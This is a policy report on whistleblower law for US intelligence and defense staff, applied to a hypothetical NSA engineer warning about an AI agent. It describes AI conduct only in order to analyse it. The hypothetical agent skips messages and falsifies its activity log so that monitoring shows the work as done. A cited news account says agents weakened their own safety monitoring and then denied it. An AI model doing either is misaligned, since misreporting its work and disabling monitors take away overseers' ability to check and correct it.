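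Valid claims can also fail because motive is hard to prove. Managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone, and most employees have some fault that could justify a poor review. Some staff told the 2016 inspectors that reprisal cases were too difficult and took too much time. Yet the law does not require certainty, and in most civilian cases the agency must prove its main defense. The inspectors found that some offices were unsure which standard of proof applied. An office that required too much proof would reject valid claims even if its investigators were impartial.

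Investigators may also favor the agency. According to The Daily Beast, the main measure of an inspector general's success was how much money the office saved, whereas a successful reprisal claim can cost the government back pay and legal fees. An agency's inspector general may know the accused managers and need their cooperation in other cases. These incentives make bias plausible, but none of the studies tests for it directly. In 2017 GAO's reviewers checked whether case files were complete and did not question the inspector general's decisions. To test for bias directly, outside investigators could re-decide a random sample of closed cases without knowing the original results.

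The difference between the intelligence agencies and the rest of the Defense Department gives some indirect evidence. If claims at the intelligence agencies succeeded at the department's 12 percent rate, the chance of at most one success in the 58 with a known result would be less than 1 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the department had selected many of its cases for their importance and upheld only one of 26 from contractors' employees, so the mix of cases could account for some of the difference. Worse investigations at the intelligence agencies could account for the rest.

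Some people get what they want without a finding of reprisal. An agency may settle early, for example by offering a transfer, and the complainant may then withdraw. GAO's 2017 study counted 42 withdrawals among the 1,197 closed cases, without giving the reasons. Even if all 42 people withdrew because they got a remedy, the share of successful cases would rise only from 1 percent to about 4.5 percent. The figures would not include settlements reached before a complaint was filed.

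A complainant whose reprisal claim is rejected may still get a good outcome, as happened in a clearance case that the Defense Department's inspector general closed in February 2025. The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* (2026) describes the file, which the website obtained through a public records request. The complainant had made four protected disclosures, including one to the inspector general about unidentified objects. Security officials moved to revoke his clearance in August 2022 and placed him on paid leave. They completed the revocation in December, but an appeals board unanimously restored his clearance the next month, and he returned to work.

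The inspector general still rejected the reprisal claim. Investigators found that a pattern of misconduct had led to the revocation, and that the officials would have made the same decision without the disclosures. The board had decided a different question, whether he could now be trusted with secrets. His case counts as a failed reprisal claim even though he regained his clearance. Regaining the clearance was a limited success, because his return to work did not immediately restore his access to special compartments.

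Success rates also leave out employees who never file a claim. Some don't report reprisal because they expect to lose, and others never report the original wrongdoing. An effective ban may also deter managers from the most obvious reprisals, so that investigators see mainly weak or ambiguous claims. A low success rate therefore doesn't show whether the ban deters reprisal. Anonymous surveys of cleared staff about unreported reprisals could help settle this.

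### Two successful claims and what followed

In the first claim to reach an External Review Panel, an NSA employee alleged that George Ellard, the agency's inspector general, had retaliated against him for reporting wasteful spending on a conference. The Defense Department's inspector general rejected the claim, but the panel reversed that decision. Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, fired Ellard, according to The Daily Beast.

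The case showed that a panel could correct a wrong decision and that an agency head might act on its finding. It may also have made other inspectors general less willing to support the system. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers, said the inspectors general had expected the first case to involve a manager and "didn't like" that it involved a fellow inspector general. McCullough's father was the Intelligence Community Inspector General at the time. The public account covers what happened to Ellard but not whether the employee received any remedy, such as back pay or a better job.

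The other successful claim concerned a security clearance. In October 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general announced that it had upheld a reprisal claim from the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group at Fort Meade, Maryland. According to DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024), the complaint alleged that a Navy official had recommended revoking the complainant's eligibility for classified information in reprisal. Courts usually refuse to examine the motive for a clearance decision, but the inspector general did examine the motive for this recommendation.

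It is unclear whether the complainant kept the clearance or received any other remedy. The inspector general's updates on earlier findings for April to September 2025 do not include the case. That may mean the Navy had already acted, but it does not show how.

Other cases on that list show how slowly a remedy can follow a finding. In 2025 the inspector general found that Honeywell, a defense contractor, had told a subcontractor to remove a security guard from its Minneapolis site. The guard had reported falsified time records, illegal drug activity and neglected security duties, among other things. The Air Force was still reviewing what to do in August 2025. A 2024 finding against another contractor, L.C. Industries, was unresolved pending a lawsuit.

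The Army did finish one case, in which the inspector general had upheld a claim that someone in a Georgia National Guard intelligence unit had restricted a service member's communications. The general who decided the case closed it without taking action against the person responsible.

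## Whether an AI safety concern counts as reportable wrongdoing

The whistleblower laws for intelligence staff do not list an unsafe AI system as a kind of wrongdoing. An engineer who wants to report one has to fit her warning into an existing category, such as a lie to Congress, a broken rule or a danger to the public.

Suppose the engineer is an NSA employee on a classified project. The project uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to sort intercepted messages and alert analysts to planned attacks on US troops. In 12 of 400 test runs, the agent skipped messages and then altered its activity log, so the monitoring software recorded the work as complete. She tells her managers, but they deploy the agent anyway. The setting of this hypothetical is realistic, since in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology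 on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

The table shows how the law would probably treat five versions of her complaint if she reports to someone on the statutory list of recipients. Sorting intercepted messages is an intelligence activity, so the complaint passes that part of the test for an urgent concern.

| Version | Urgent concern? | Protected disclosure? |
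|---|---|---|
| Managers gave Congress a false account of the tests | Yes, if the tests were material | Yes, as a breach of law, if she reasonably believes they lied |
| Managers broke a binding rule | Yes, if the breach was serious or flagrant | Yes |
| Managers broke no rule, but the danger is concrete | Probably, as a serious problem or deficiency | Probably, as a danger to public safety |
| The danger is serious but speculative | Doubtful | Not as a danger, but possibly as mismanagement |
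| The engineer simply thinks the risk is too high | No | No |

A complaint that is not an urgent concern can still lead to an investigation. IC OIG has a mandate to investigate complaints about "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety" in activities under the Director of National Intelligence. But such an investigation does not require anyone to send the complaint to Congress.

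### A false account of the tests

If a manager told the intelligence committees that the agent had passed all its safety tests, the engineer has to show what the manager said, that it was false, and that it was material. She does not have to predict any harm. Materiality should be easy to establish, because a committee deciding whether to fund the agent would want to know that the agent had falsified its logs.

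A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity is an urgent concern in its own right, and on a literal reading it counts even if the person who made it didn't know it was false. Section 3234, the law against job reprisals in the intelligence agencies, does not mention false statements. But knowingly lying to Congress is a federal crime, so an engineer who reports a manager they reasonably believe did so is reporting a breach of law.

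Her main problem is evidence, because managers brief the committees in closed sessions and she may never learn what they said. IC OIG recently rejected a complaint partly because the complainant was speculating about officials' motives. Her complaint will be stronger if she can compare a briefing slide with the test report and avoid claims about motive.

A half-truth is harder to report. If the manager told the committees only that the agent had met its accuracy target, the statement may be true. She would then have to allege that the manager willfully withheld the other results, and she would need some evidence of intent, such as an email telling staff to leave those results out of the briefing.

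### Which AI rules managers could break

A broken rule is also easier to report than a danger. Section 3234 protects a report of a breach of federal law or regulation even if the breach put no one at risk. To qualify as an urgent concern, the breach must be "serious or flagrant". Deploying the agent without required testing might meet that standard, but filing a test report a week late would not.

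It is hard to find a rule that applies, because most of the AI provisions Congress has enacted for national security direct officials to write standards, and few specify what a project manager must do.

The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the head of each intelligence element to "track and evaluate" the performance of its AI, including safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The duty covers systems that agencies buy as well as those they build. If the NSA had never evaluated the agent's safety, the engineer could report a breach. But the agency did test it, and the act does not specify what an agency must do about a bad result, so deploying the agent after a failed test does not clearly break this provision.

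The act also directs the intelligence community's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer to set testing standards "in proportion to risk", including safety benchmarks, but gives no deadline. Its examples of common uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, all simpler than an agent that acts on its own. Another provision extends the community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that agencies run in classified environments. That qualifier leaves room for exceptions, but an agency cannot ignore the policies just because it bought a commercial model. The act's most concrete prohibition requires agencies to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese application, from their national security systems under standards that the Director writes.

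According to IC OIG, its discussions with Congress about the use of AI in the Director's office led to several of the act's AI provisions. IC OIG, which would assess the engineer's complaint, should therefore have some familiarity with AI.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which has its own provisions in the same legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the main ones. Section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI systems the department uses, covering risks such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Section 1533 creates a team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and performance standards. A manager can't violate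 the policy or the framework until officials have written it.

The text closest to the engineer's case is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive that President Trump signed that June. Under it, national security agencies "shall assure" that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to watch how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". An agent that falsifies its own log reduces that ability, so the engineer could argue that deploying it violates the directive.

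Her managers could answer that they designed the agent to be controllable and that no system is perfect. They could point out that the same directive tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". They could also argue that a presidential memorandum is neither an executive order, which the urgent-concern statute mentions, nor a law or regulation. This last argument matters less for an urgent concern, which can also be a serious "problem" or "deficiency". For a protected disclosure, she needs only a reasonable belief that someone broke a rule. The directive states that it creates no enforceable rights, but she would be citing it as evidence of wrongdoing rather than suing to enforce it.

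More specific rules may now exist, because the directive's deadlines for them have passed. Officials had 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, a revised directive on autonomy in weapons, and a classified annex. They had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The engineer should check what officials have issued, including on classified networks, because a detailed testing requirement would be much easier to apply than the directive's general terms.

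The directive also rescinded a Biden administration memorandum on the same subject. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the earlier memorandum came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps for protecting people's rights. The change probably made some complaints harder to bring, because a whistleblower can show more easily that someone broke a specific prohibition than that someone neglected a general principle.

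Rules that are not mainly about model safety may also help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that match or exceed those for other federal systems. If security rules required the agency to keep an accurate log and the agent altered it, the engineer could report a security breach without arguing about AI. Projects that use AI to write code also have to follow separate guidance, which took effect on September 8, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

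### How tribunals read "substantial and specific danger"

If her managers broke no rule, the engineer has to rely on section 3234's protection for reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Civil service law uses the same phrase. Employees cannot sue under section 3234, so the best guide to the phrase is civil service cases, especially Teresa Chambers's.

Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which patrols parks and some highways around Washington. In 2003 she told a newspaper reporter and a congressional aide that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave and fired her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld her dismissal, reasoning that she had only voiced a policy disagreement "over which reasonable minds might differ".

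The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), from the court that hears appeals from the board, rejected that reasoning. The board had used the test for gross mismanagement, under which a lawful policy counts as wrongdoing only if reasonable people could not debate that it was a mistake. Dangers to the public need a separate test, because a person who disagrees with a policy may also reveal a danger that the policy creates. The court listed three factors:

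- **Likelihood:** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.
- **Timing:** Harm that is likely soon counts for much more than harm that is likely only in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm:** The worse the potential consequences, the more substantial the danger.

The court quoted a 1978 Senate report to show which complaints are protected. In the report's examples, protection covers a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who warns that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough for the environment.

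Chambers lost again before the board, but the Federal Circuit held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that her statement about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway was protected. She had said that accidents had increased on the parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The harm had already happened, she had identified the place and the cause, and her expertise helped make her belief reasonable. Her remark that she had requested another $8 million was not protected, because it revealed no danger by itself. The NSA engineer should therefore explain how each fact she discloses relates to the danger, since her agency may be free to punish her for disclosing facts that she doesn't connect to it.

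The court observed that successful claims had involved either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". Two of its examples come from defense work. A designer of body armor warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. An employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. Her detailed account was enough for the board to hear her case, but not necessarily for her to win it.

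Both examples help the NSA engineer's case, because neither employee had to wait for a disaster. The body armor case also suggests that a danger to troops can be a danger to public safety. If she can show that the deployed agent has already skipped a message about a planned attack, she can name the system, the fault and the people at risk, and her disclosure is probably protected.

It is probably an urgent concern as well, though the statute does not use the word "danger". She would call the fault a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity. If her managers called it a policy choice, she could answer that she is reporting that analysts do not receive alerts they rely on, not disputing whether to use AI. The inspector general would decide between them, and none of the recent complaints to IC OIG has qualified as an urgent concern.

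### Why forecasts about AI strain the test

The factors in *Chambers* work best when people know roughly how a system fails. For AI systems that knowledge is often missing.

The likelihood of harm is hard to estimate from these tests. The agent falsified its log in 3 percent of test runs. At that rate, sorting 5,000 batches of messages a day would produce 150 falsified logs. But the chance of harm in any batch is the chance of a falsified log multiplied by the chance that a falsified log hides something important, and the tests may not measure the second probability. The 3 percent rate may also be too high for ordinary use, if the testers built situations that tempted the agent to cut corners, or too low, if the agent hid some cases. If a deployed agent runs for months without a recorded incident, it may be working well, or its monitors may be missing incidents.

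It is also often harder to estimate when a model will cause harm than when a worn part will fail, because the timing may depend on what access managers give the model next year. The Federal Circuit cited an earlier ruling that disclosing a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is not protected. On a strict reading, that would exclude most warnings about models that do not exist yet.

The third factor, consequences, seems to favor AI warnings because the feared harms are so large. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes the AI Futures Project, a research group that counts "loss of control" among the top risks of superintelligent AI. But the statute requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, and the court used consequences to measure the first and likelihood and timing to measure the second. A forecast of human extinction could therefore fail for lack of detail,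 even though a warning about a faulty road patrol schedule passes. Risk analysts often multiply the size of a harm by its probability, so that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify action. The court did not say whether strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another, so a tribunal has some latitude.

The engineer's best reply is to compare her warning to that of the nuclear engineer in the Senate report. He can report that a safeguard is inadequate without predicting the date of an accident, and monitoring software is a safeguard too. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers broadly agree about what happens to a reactor without cooling, while AI experts disagree about what a poorly monitored model would do. But she needs only a reasonable belief, so she does not have to convince every expert.

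Now suppose that the agent altered its log only in an artificial test and lost no real messages. The engineer fears that a future version with wider access will disable the agency's security controls. This warning is serious, but an inspector general who followed *Chambers* would probably find it too speculative to be a protected report of danger.

She might do better to allege mismanagement. For government employees, section 3234 does not require mismanagement to be "gross", so she may not have to show that the decision was wrong beyond debate. Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies would have to show this, and few decisions about deploying AI would meet that standard. It is unclear how much less she would have to show, because inspectors general decide these cases and courts do not review them.

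Her complaint could also qualify as an urgent concern if the weakness in monitoring is already serious, regardless of what a later model might do. She should therefore begin with that weakness and give the forecast as a reason to fix it.

### What concrete evidence looks like

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two incidents that show what such a present fault might look like. OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

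Records of this episode would make the engineer's complaint much more concrete. They could include the instruction, the change to the monitoring, the agent's denial and a system log that contradicts it. Together they would show which system lost which safeguard and when. Investigators could check most of this without taking a position on the future of AI.

The records would not show whether the agent was hiding its work or only pursuing the backlog too persistently. An engineer could not prove from logs that the agent was plotting against its operators, so a report that claimed this would be open to dispute. It would be safer to report that the agent turned off a monitor and gave a false account of doing so, because the loss of the monitor matters whatever the reason. The records also would not prove that anyone was harmed, so she would still have to explain what the monitor was meant to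 prevent.

### A disagreement about risk

In the last version, the managers told Congress the truth and followed every rule. They added a human check on the agent's work and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The engineer has no new evidence but thinks the risk is too high.

Her complaint is neither an urgent concern nor a protected disclosure. The urgent-concern statute excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and section 3234 has no category for a lawful decision that an employee considers unwise. These limits have a good reason, since someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and that decision would never be final if every overruled employee had a right to take it to Congress. The drawback is that the overruled employee is sometimes right, and an expert may recognize a danger before she can prove it.

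If she later finds that the human reviewers miss most of the falsified logs, she would have evidence to report as well as her opinion. Under *Chambers*, a person who reveals a danger does not lose protection just because she also opposes the policy behind it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill written for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), on May 15, 2025, and it has a companion bill in the House (H.R. 3460). Smulison, who writes for an advocacy group that supports the legislation, describes both bills as pending. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

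The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and reports of an "AI violation". It defines an AI violation as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or an inadequate response to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to national security, public health or public safety.

This definition borrows the civil service phrase but is broader than section 3234, which does not mention danger to national security. A model that leaked the names of spies might endanger national security without obviously threatening public health or safety. The definition is also narrower in one way, because it covers a failure to respond to a danger rather than the danger alone. If managers learned of a fault and promptly fixed it, there might be no violation to report.

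Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, favor the bill but conclude that it would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms". They give the example of a company whose evaluators find that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff believe are easy to get around, then publicly misrepresents the results. An employee who reported this to the government would be warning of a future harm, but would have test results to support the warning.

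The remedies would be much stronger than those for intelligence staff. According to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court after 180 days. An employee who won could get the job back with double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

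The bill would probably do little for the NSA engineer. Its supporters present it as protection for AI industry workers, and their summaries do not mention classified information or security clearances. The bill could be more useful to an employee of the company that supplied the model. If she found the same fault in unclassified tests of the commercial version, she could report it to Congress or a regulator without revealing anything about the classified project.

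An employee whose evidence came from the classified project would still face the existing obstacles. Bullock and Arnold describe the bill as protecting people who "lawfully disclose" information, and the executive branch holds that giving Congress classified information without permission is unlawful. If the government withdrew her access and the company then fired her for lacking it, the company could cite *Egan*, as Raytheon did.

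## Whether a warning from a classified AI project would reach someone able to act

The law probably lets an engineer report a dangerous fault in a classified AI system if she can document it. Whether her warning reaches anyone who can fix the fault depends on who employs her and which agency runs the project. She can lawfully take it outside the project to an inspector general, and from there it can go to a few members of Congress and their cleared staff, but not to outside scientists, other AI companies or the public.

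### Classified AI work in 2026

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype military AI tools. The tools now on the department's classified networks are based on those prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on contract documents the outlet sued to obtain. The companies also agreed to help the department forecast the risks of future models.

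Anthropic later refused to let the department use its models on classified networks unless the contract ruled out domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. By September 10, 2026, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Users of Maven, a Palantir platform for combining intelligence and commanding forces, now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The White House later counted eight companies with agreements for classified networks, while DW lists seven that signed in May: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection.

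In April the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, despite the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The next month officials told reporters that they were finalizing a classified contract to keep that access (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic has placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report. Parts of the agency lost access to a newer version in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). By August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all commercial models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

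The NSA also tests models for the rest of the government. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directs it to run a classified process that measures how well AI models can hack. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers may or may not learn the results. A joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command is working out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of its expertise (The Decoder).

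In all these cases, private companies train the models, and agencies adapt, test and use them. A secret national AI project, in which the government would direct development of the most capable models, is publicly known only from proposals and predictions. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people across most tasks. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take charge of such work and move the leading researchers to a secure site.

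### Four people with the same warning

Company staff work alongside officials on some of these systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The agreement does not cover defense intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. The Intercept found that OpenAI's engineers may work with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives those engineers anywhere to take a safety concern.

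Suppose four people each find that an AI agent skips items and then alters its log to hide the gap. Two of them work on the NSA's message-sorting agent. The other two use a similar agent in a military command system outside the intelligence community. The table shows where each could take the warning.

| Worker | First lawful recipient | Committees reached | Who can delay it | Remedy for reprisal |
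|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA civil servant | A supervisor, or the inspector general of the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community | Intelligence | The inspector general, and the agency head or Director of National Intelligence | Agency head decides after an inspector general's review, with no court |
| AI company employee contracted to the NSA | The same, or a company supervisor responsible for the subject | Intelligence | The same officials | The same |
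| AI company employee contracted to a defense office outside the intelligence community | The Defense Department's inspector general | Usually armed services, with no guaranteed delivery | The inspector general, the Secretary of Defense and officials who control access to the project | Agency head can issue orders to the company, then a jury trial |
| Service member | An inspector general, or a member of Congress with access | Usually armed services, with no guaranteed delivery | The inspector general, the Secretary and officials who control access | Secretary of the service decides, then a records board and court review |

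The NSA civil servant has the clearest path, though only 17 of the 318 complaints that the intelligence community's inspector general (IC OIG) opened between October 2025 and March 2026 came from the NSA. Other NSA complaints may have gone to the agency's own inspector general, and the total does not include those.

The company engineer at the NSA can use the same channels but is easier to remove, because the agency can order the company to take her off the contract. The colleagues who trained the model may be best able to explain why it alters its logs, but she can discuss the classified details only with people who have a clearance and a need to know.

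The engineer at the defense office has better remedies for reprisal. If the company fires her for reporting the fault, she can eventually seek a jury trial, unless the case depends on her clearance. But she has a worse channel for reporting it, because DoD OIG takes urgent concerns only from civilian and contractor staff of four intelligence agencies, and IC OIG turns away people whose employers do no intelligence work. IC OIG's test is based on the employer, so an engineer whose company also holds an NSA contract could argue that she passes even if she doesn't work on that contract. She would still have to show that the fault concerned an intelligence activity, which may be possible for a system like Maven that combines intelligence from many sources.

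A service member may approach any member of Congress but has no special procedure for sharing classified information. The safest first step is to ask the armed services committees for a secure meeting about a safety problem.

### What has to go right

The argument that these routes are good enough depends on seven conditions:

1. The law covers the worker.
2. The subject of the warning qualifies.
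3. The inspector general can see the evidence and has the skill to judge it.
4. No official implicated in the complaint blocks its delivery.
5. The recipients in Congress have access to the project.
6. They understand the warning.
7. They can stop or change the project in time.

The law is mostly clear about which workers it covers. All four people have a lawful recipient for a warning and some protection from reprisal, although contractors to the military services' intelligence arms may lack protection for their jobs. Whether the subject of a warning qualifies is partly a matter of judgment. A documented fault probably qualifies and a forecast about future models often does not, but an inspector general applies the definitions, and courts do not review the decision.

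**Access to the evidence.** Inspectors general have a legal right to the records, but they may have to request them from the people they are investigating. With AI, some of the evidence may also be on a company's computers. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safety controls in the cloud. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor proprietary systems properly, and an inspector general cannot get data from an agency that never received it. IC OIG can subpoena information but issued no subpoenas of its own between October 2025 and March 2026.

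**Technical skill.** IC OIG has some experience with AI, but none of its recent projects whose unclassified titles reveal their subject is about AI. Another project is an inspection of an unnamed "sensitive" program, and the classified version of IC OIG's report may describe more. The office already pays outside specialists to assess information security and could presumably do the same for AI, but finding cleared experts and getting them onto a program's access list within 14 days would be hard. Many of the government's own experts work at the NSA, so if the complaint is about an NSA project, the inspector general may have to rely on colleagues of the people accused.

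In the first 14 days, the inspector general has to decide only whether the complaint appears credible, not whether the model is safe. The complainant can make that decision easier by making a specific claim that can be checked against records. An investigator who knows little about AI can compare the agent's log with the system's own record of which messages the agent opened, but would need much more expertise to judge a claim that the agent is deceptive by nature.

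The deadline for delivering a complaint to Congress applies only if the inspector general finds the complaint both urgent and credible. Otherwise it can wait for months, as the one about Tulsi Gabbard did. No statute requires anyone to send Congress a warning from a defense office outside the intelligence community. An official could delay an AI warning without any corrupt motive, because President Trump's June directive on AI in national security requires agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and the official may sincerely see the complaint as one.

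**Access in Congress.** The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, so some of their members and staff will probably have access to an ordinary NSA project, though they may not if the agency restricts it to the Gang of Eight. Access to military projects is harder to predict because an AI system could belong to a Defense Department special access program for acquisition, intelligence, or operations and support. In that case, only a few committee leaders might have access.

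Lawmakers have shown interest in AI safety, but a committee may lack the means to check a technical warning. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked about reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also refers to the NSA's new classified tests. In August lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. If agency staff tell a committee that they have fixed a fault, the committee needs an expert with a clearance and access to the project to find out whether they are right.

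Whether recipients can assess a complaint also depends on how they are allowed to read it. The Gang of Eight had to read the complaint about Gabbard without taking notes. Reading without notes may be enough for a short allegation about a withheld report, but hardly anyone could assess the records of 400 test runs that way.

**Stopping the project in time.** Congress cannot order a program manager to switch off a model immediately, and cutting a budget usually takes months. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that even a willing department can be slow to stop using a model. The Pentagon moved against the company at the end of February and had not finished replacing the company's models in classified systems in September, although Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's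 models in the bombing of Iran despite the ban.

Delay also does harm. At 150 false logs a day, as in the earlier example, the NSA's agent would produce about 3,150 in the 21 days that the urgent-concern procedure allows for a credible complaint. If the complaint takes 257 days, as the one about Gabbard did, the agent would produce about 38,550. By then the agency may also have replaced the model, and it can tell the committees that the complaint is out of date. A complaint that also describes how managers ignored their own test results would still matter, because the same managers will handle the next model.

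The company may be able to act faster than Congress. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety measures and could end the contract if the government broke its terms. An OpenAI engineer could therefore tell the company's cleared safety researchers, who might fix the fault within days. She should also tell the inspector general, because the law may not protect her for telling the researchers, and because the company has a commercial reason to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon, which Anthropic's case showed can harm a company.

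Outsiders can also struggle to tell who is in charge. The Pentagon's AI office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office this fall and now names only two leaders on its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials would not confirm who directs Maven. A committee can demand the name but would need a reason to do so.

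A warning can be unlikely to succeed even if each condition it depends on is fairly likely to hold. Suppose the law covers the worker and her subject qualifies, and each of the other five conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding. If the five are independent, the chance that they all hold is only about 33 percent (0.8^5). Nobody knows the real chances, and the conditions are not independent. A determined committee chair can improve several at once by obtaining access, hiring experts and pressing the agency to act, while a hostile agency head can make several worse.

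### The case for the existing routes

The evidence may be dangerous to publish. Test results that show when the NSA's agent skips messages could also show an enemy how to write messages it will skip. An inspector general can examine the full results in secret, whereas outside scientists would have to work from a redacted summary. Cleared recipients may therefore be better able to judge the fault than a larger group with less information.

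Members of Congress can also compel testimony and make the next year's funding depend on fixing the problem, which scientists and journalists cannot do. The 2019 Ukraine complaint reached the intelligence committees 44 days after it was dated, later than Congress intended but soon enough for the House to act.

An inspector general can sometimes get a problem fixed without Congress. After receiving information through its hotline, IC OIG inspected the office that keeps the Director's organization running in an emergency, ahead of the February 2026 State of the Union address. Managers began making corrections before the speech in response to interim findings, and agreed to all nine recommendations. A warning about an unreliable AI agent is also about whether a system will work when people need it, so this case may be a better precedent than the Ukraine complaint.

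The new Congress may be more receptive to a warning. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) urges it to demand answers about the administration's treatment of the intelligence agencies. Committee leaders who are already investigating those agencies have a reason to listen to the agencies' employees.

### The case against them

The Ukraine complaint is a poor guide to how an AI warning would fare. It concerned a phone call that any member of Congress could understand, and it accused a President whom the House majority already opposed. A warning about falsified logs might benefit neither political party. If members of Congress did nothing, voters wouldn't know, because the warning would be secret.

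None of the seven recent urgent-concern complaints to IC OIG went to Congress, which is also discouraging. Some may have deserved to fail, and none of those with published details was about AI. But an inspector general who set aside complaints for lack of documents and witnesses might also set aside a warning from an engineer whose evidence is on an inaccessible system.

Secrecy also excludes people who might notice mistakes. Bullock and Arnold argue that the only people able to identify a model's risks are often those who helped create it. They list other ways a government could learn of dangers, such as outside audits and reports of harmful incidents, but note that US law mostly does not require them. Most outside auditors could not take part in a classified project, so the government would rely more on the few insiders willing to speak.

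Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2025 that if highly capable AI were developed in secret, only a small group of insiders would work on keeping it under control, while most of the experts who could help would not know what was happening. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's reliance on companies to forecast the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her argument applies to agencies too, since the NSA both uses frontier models and runs the classified tests of them.

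An inspector general provides some independence, but usually only after someone complains. In open research, a stranger can repeat the engineer's test and find that she was wrong or that the fault is worse than she thought. The lawful routes have no equivalent check. A panel of cleared outside experts could provide one, but an inspector general or committee would have to arrange it.

Secrecy does less damage to this process today than it would in a secret national project. The models on classified networks are mostly versions of commercial ones, so outside researchers can find some of the same faults in the public versions, and the company can then fix them in both. Those researchers cannot test the classified data, the military's changes to a model or the way officers use it. In a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted, there might be no public version to test, and an engineer's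 warning would depend entirely on the inspector general and Congress.
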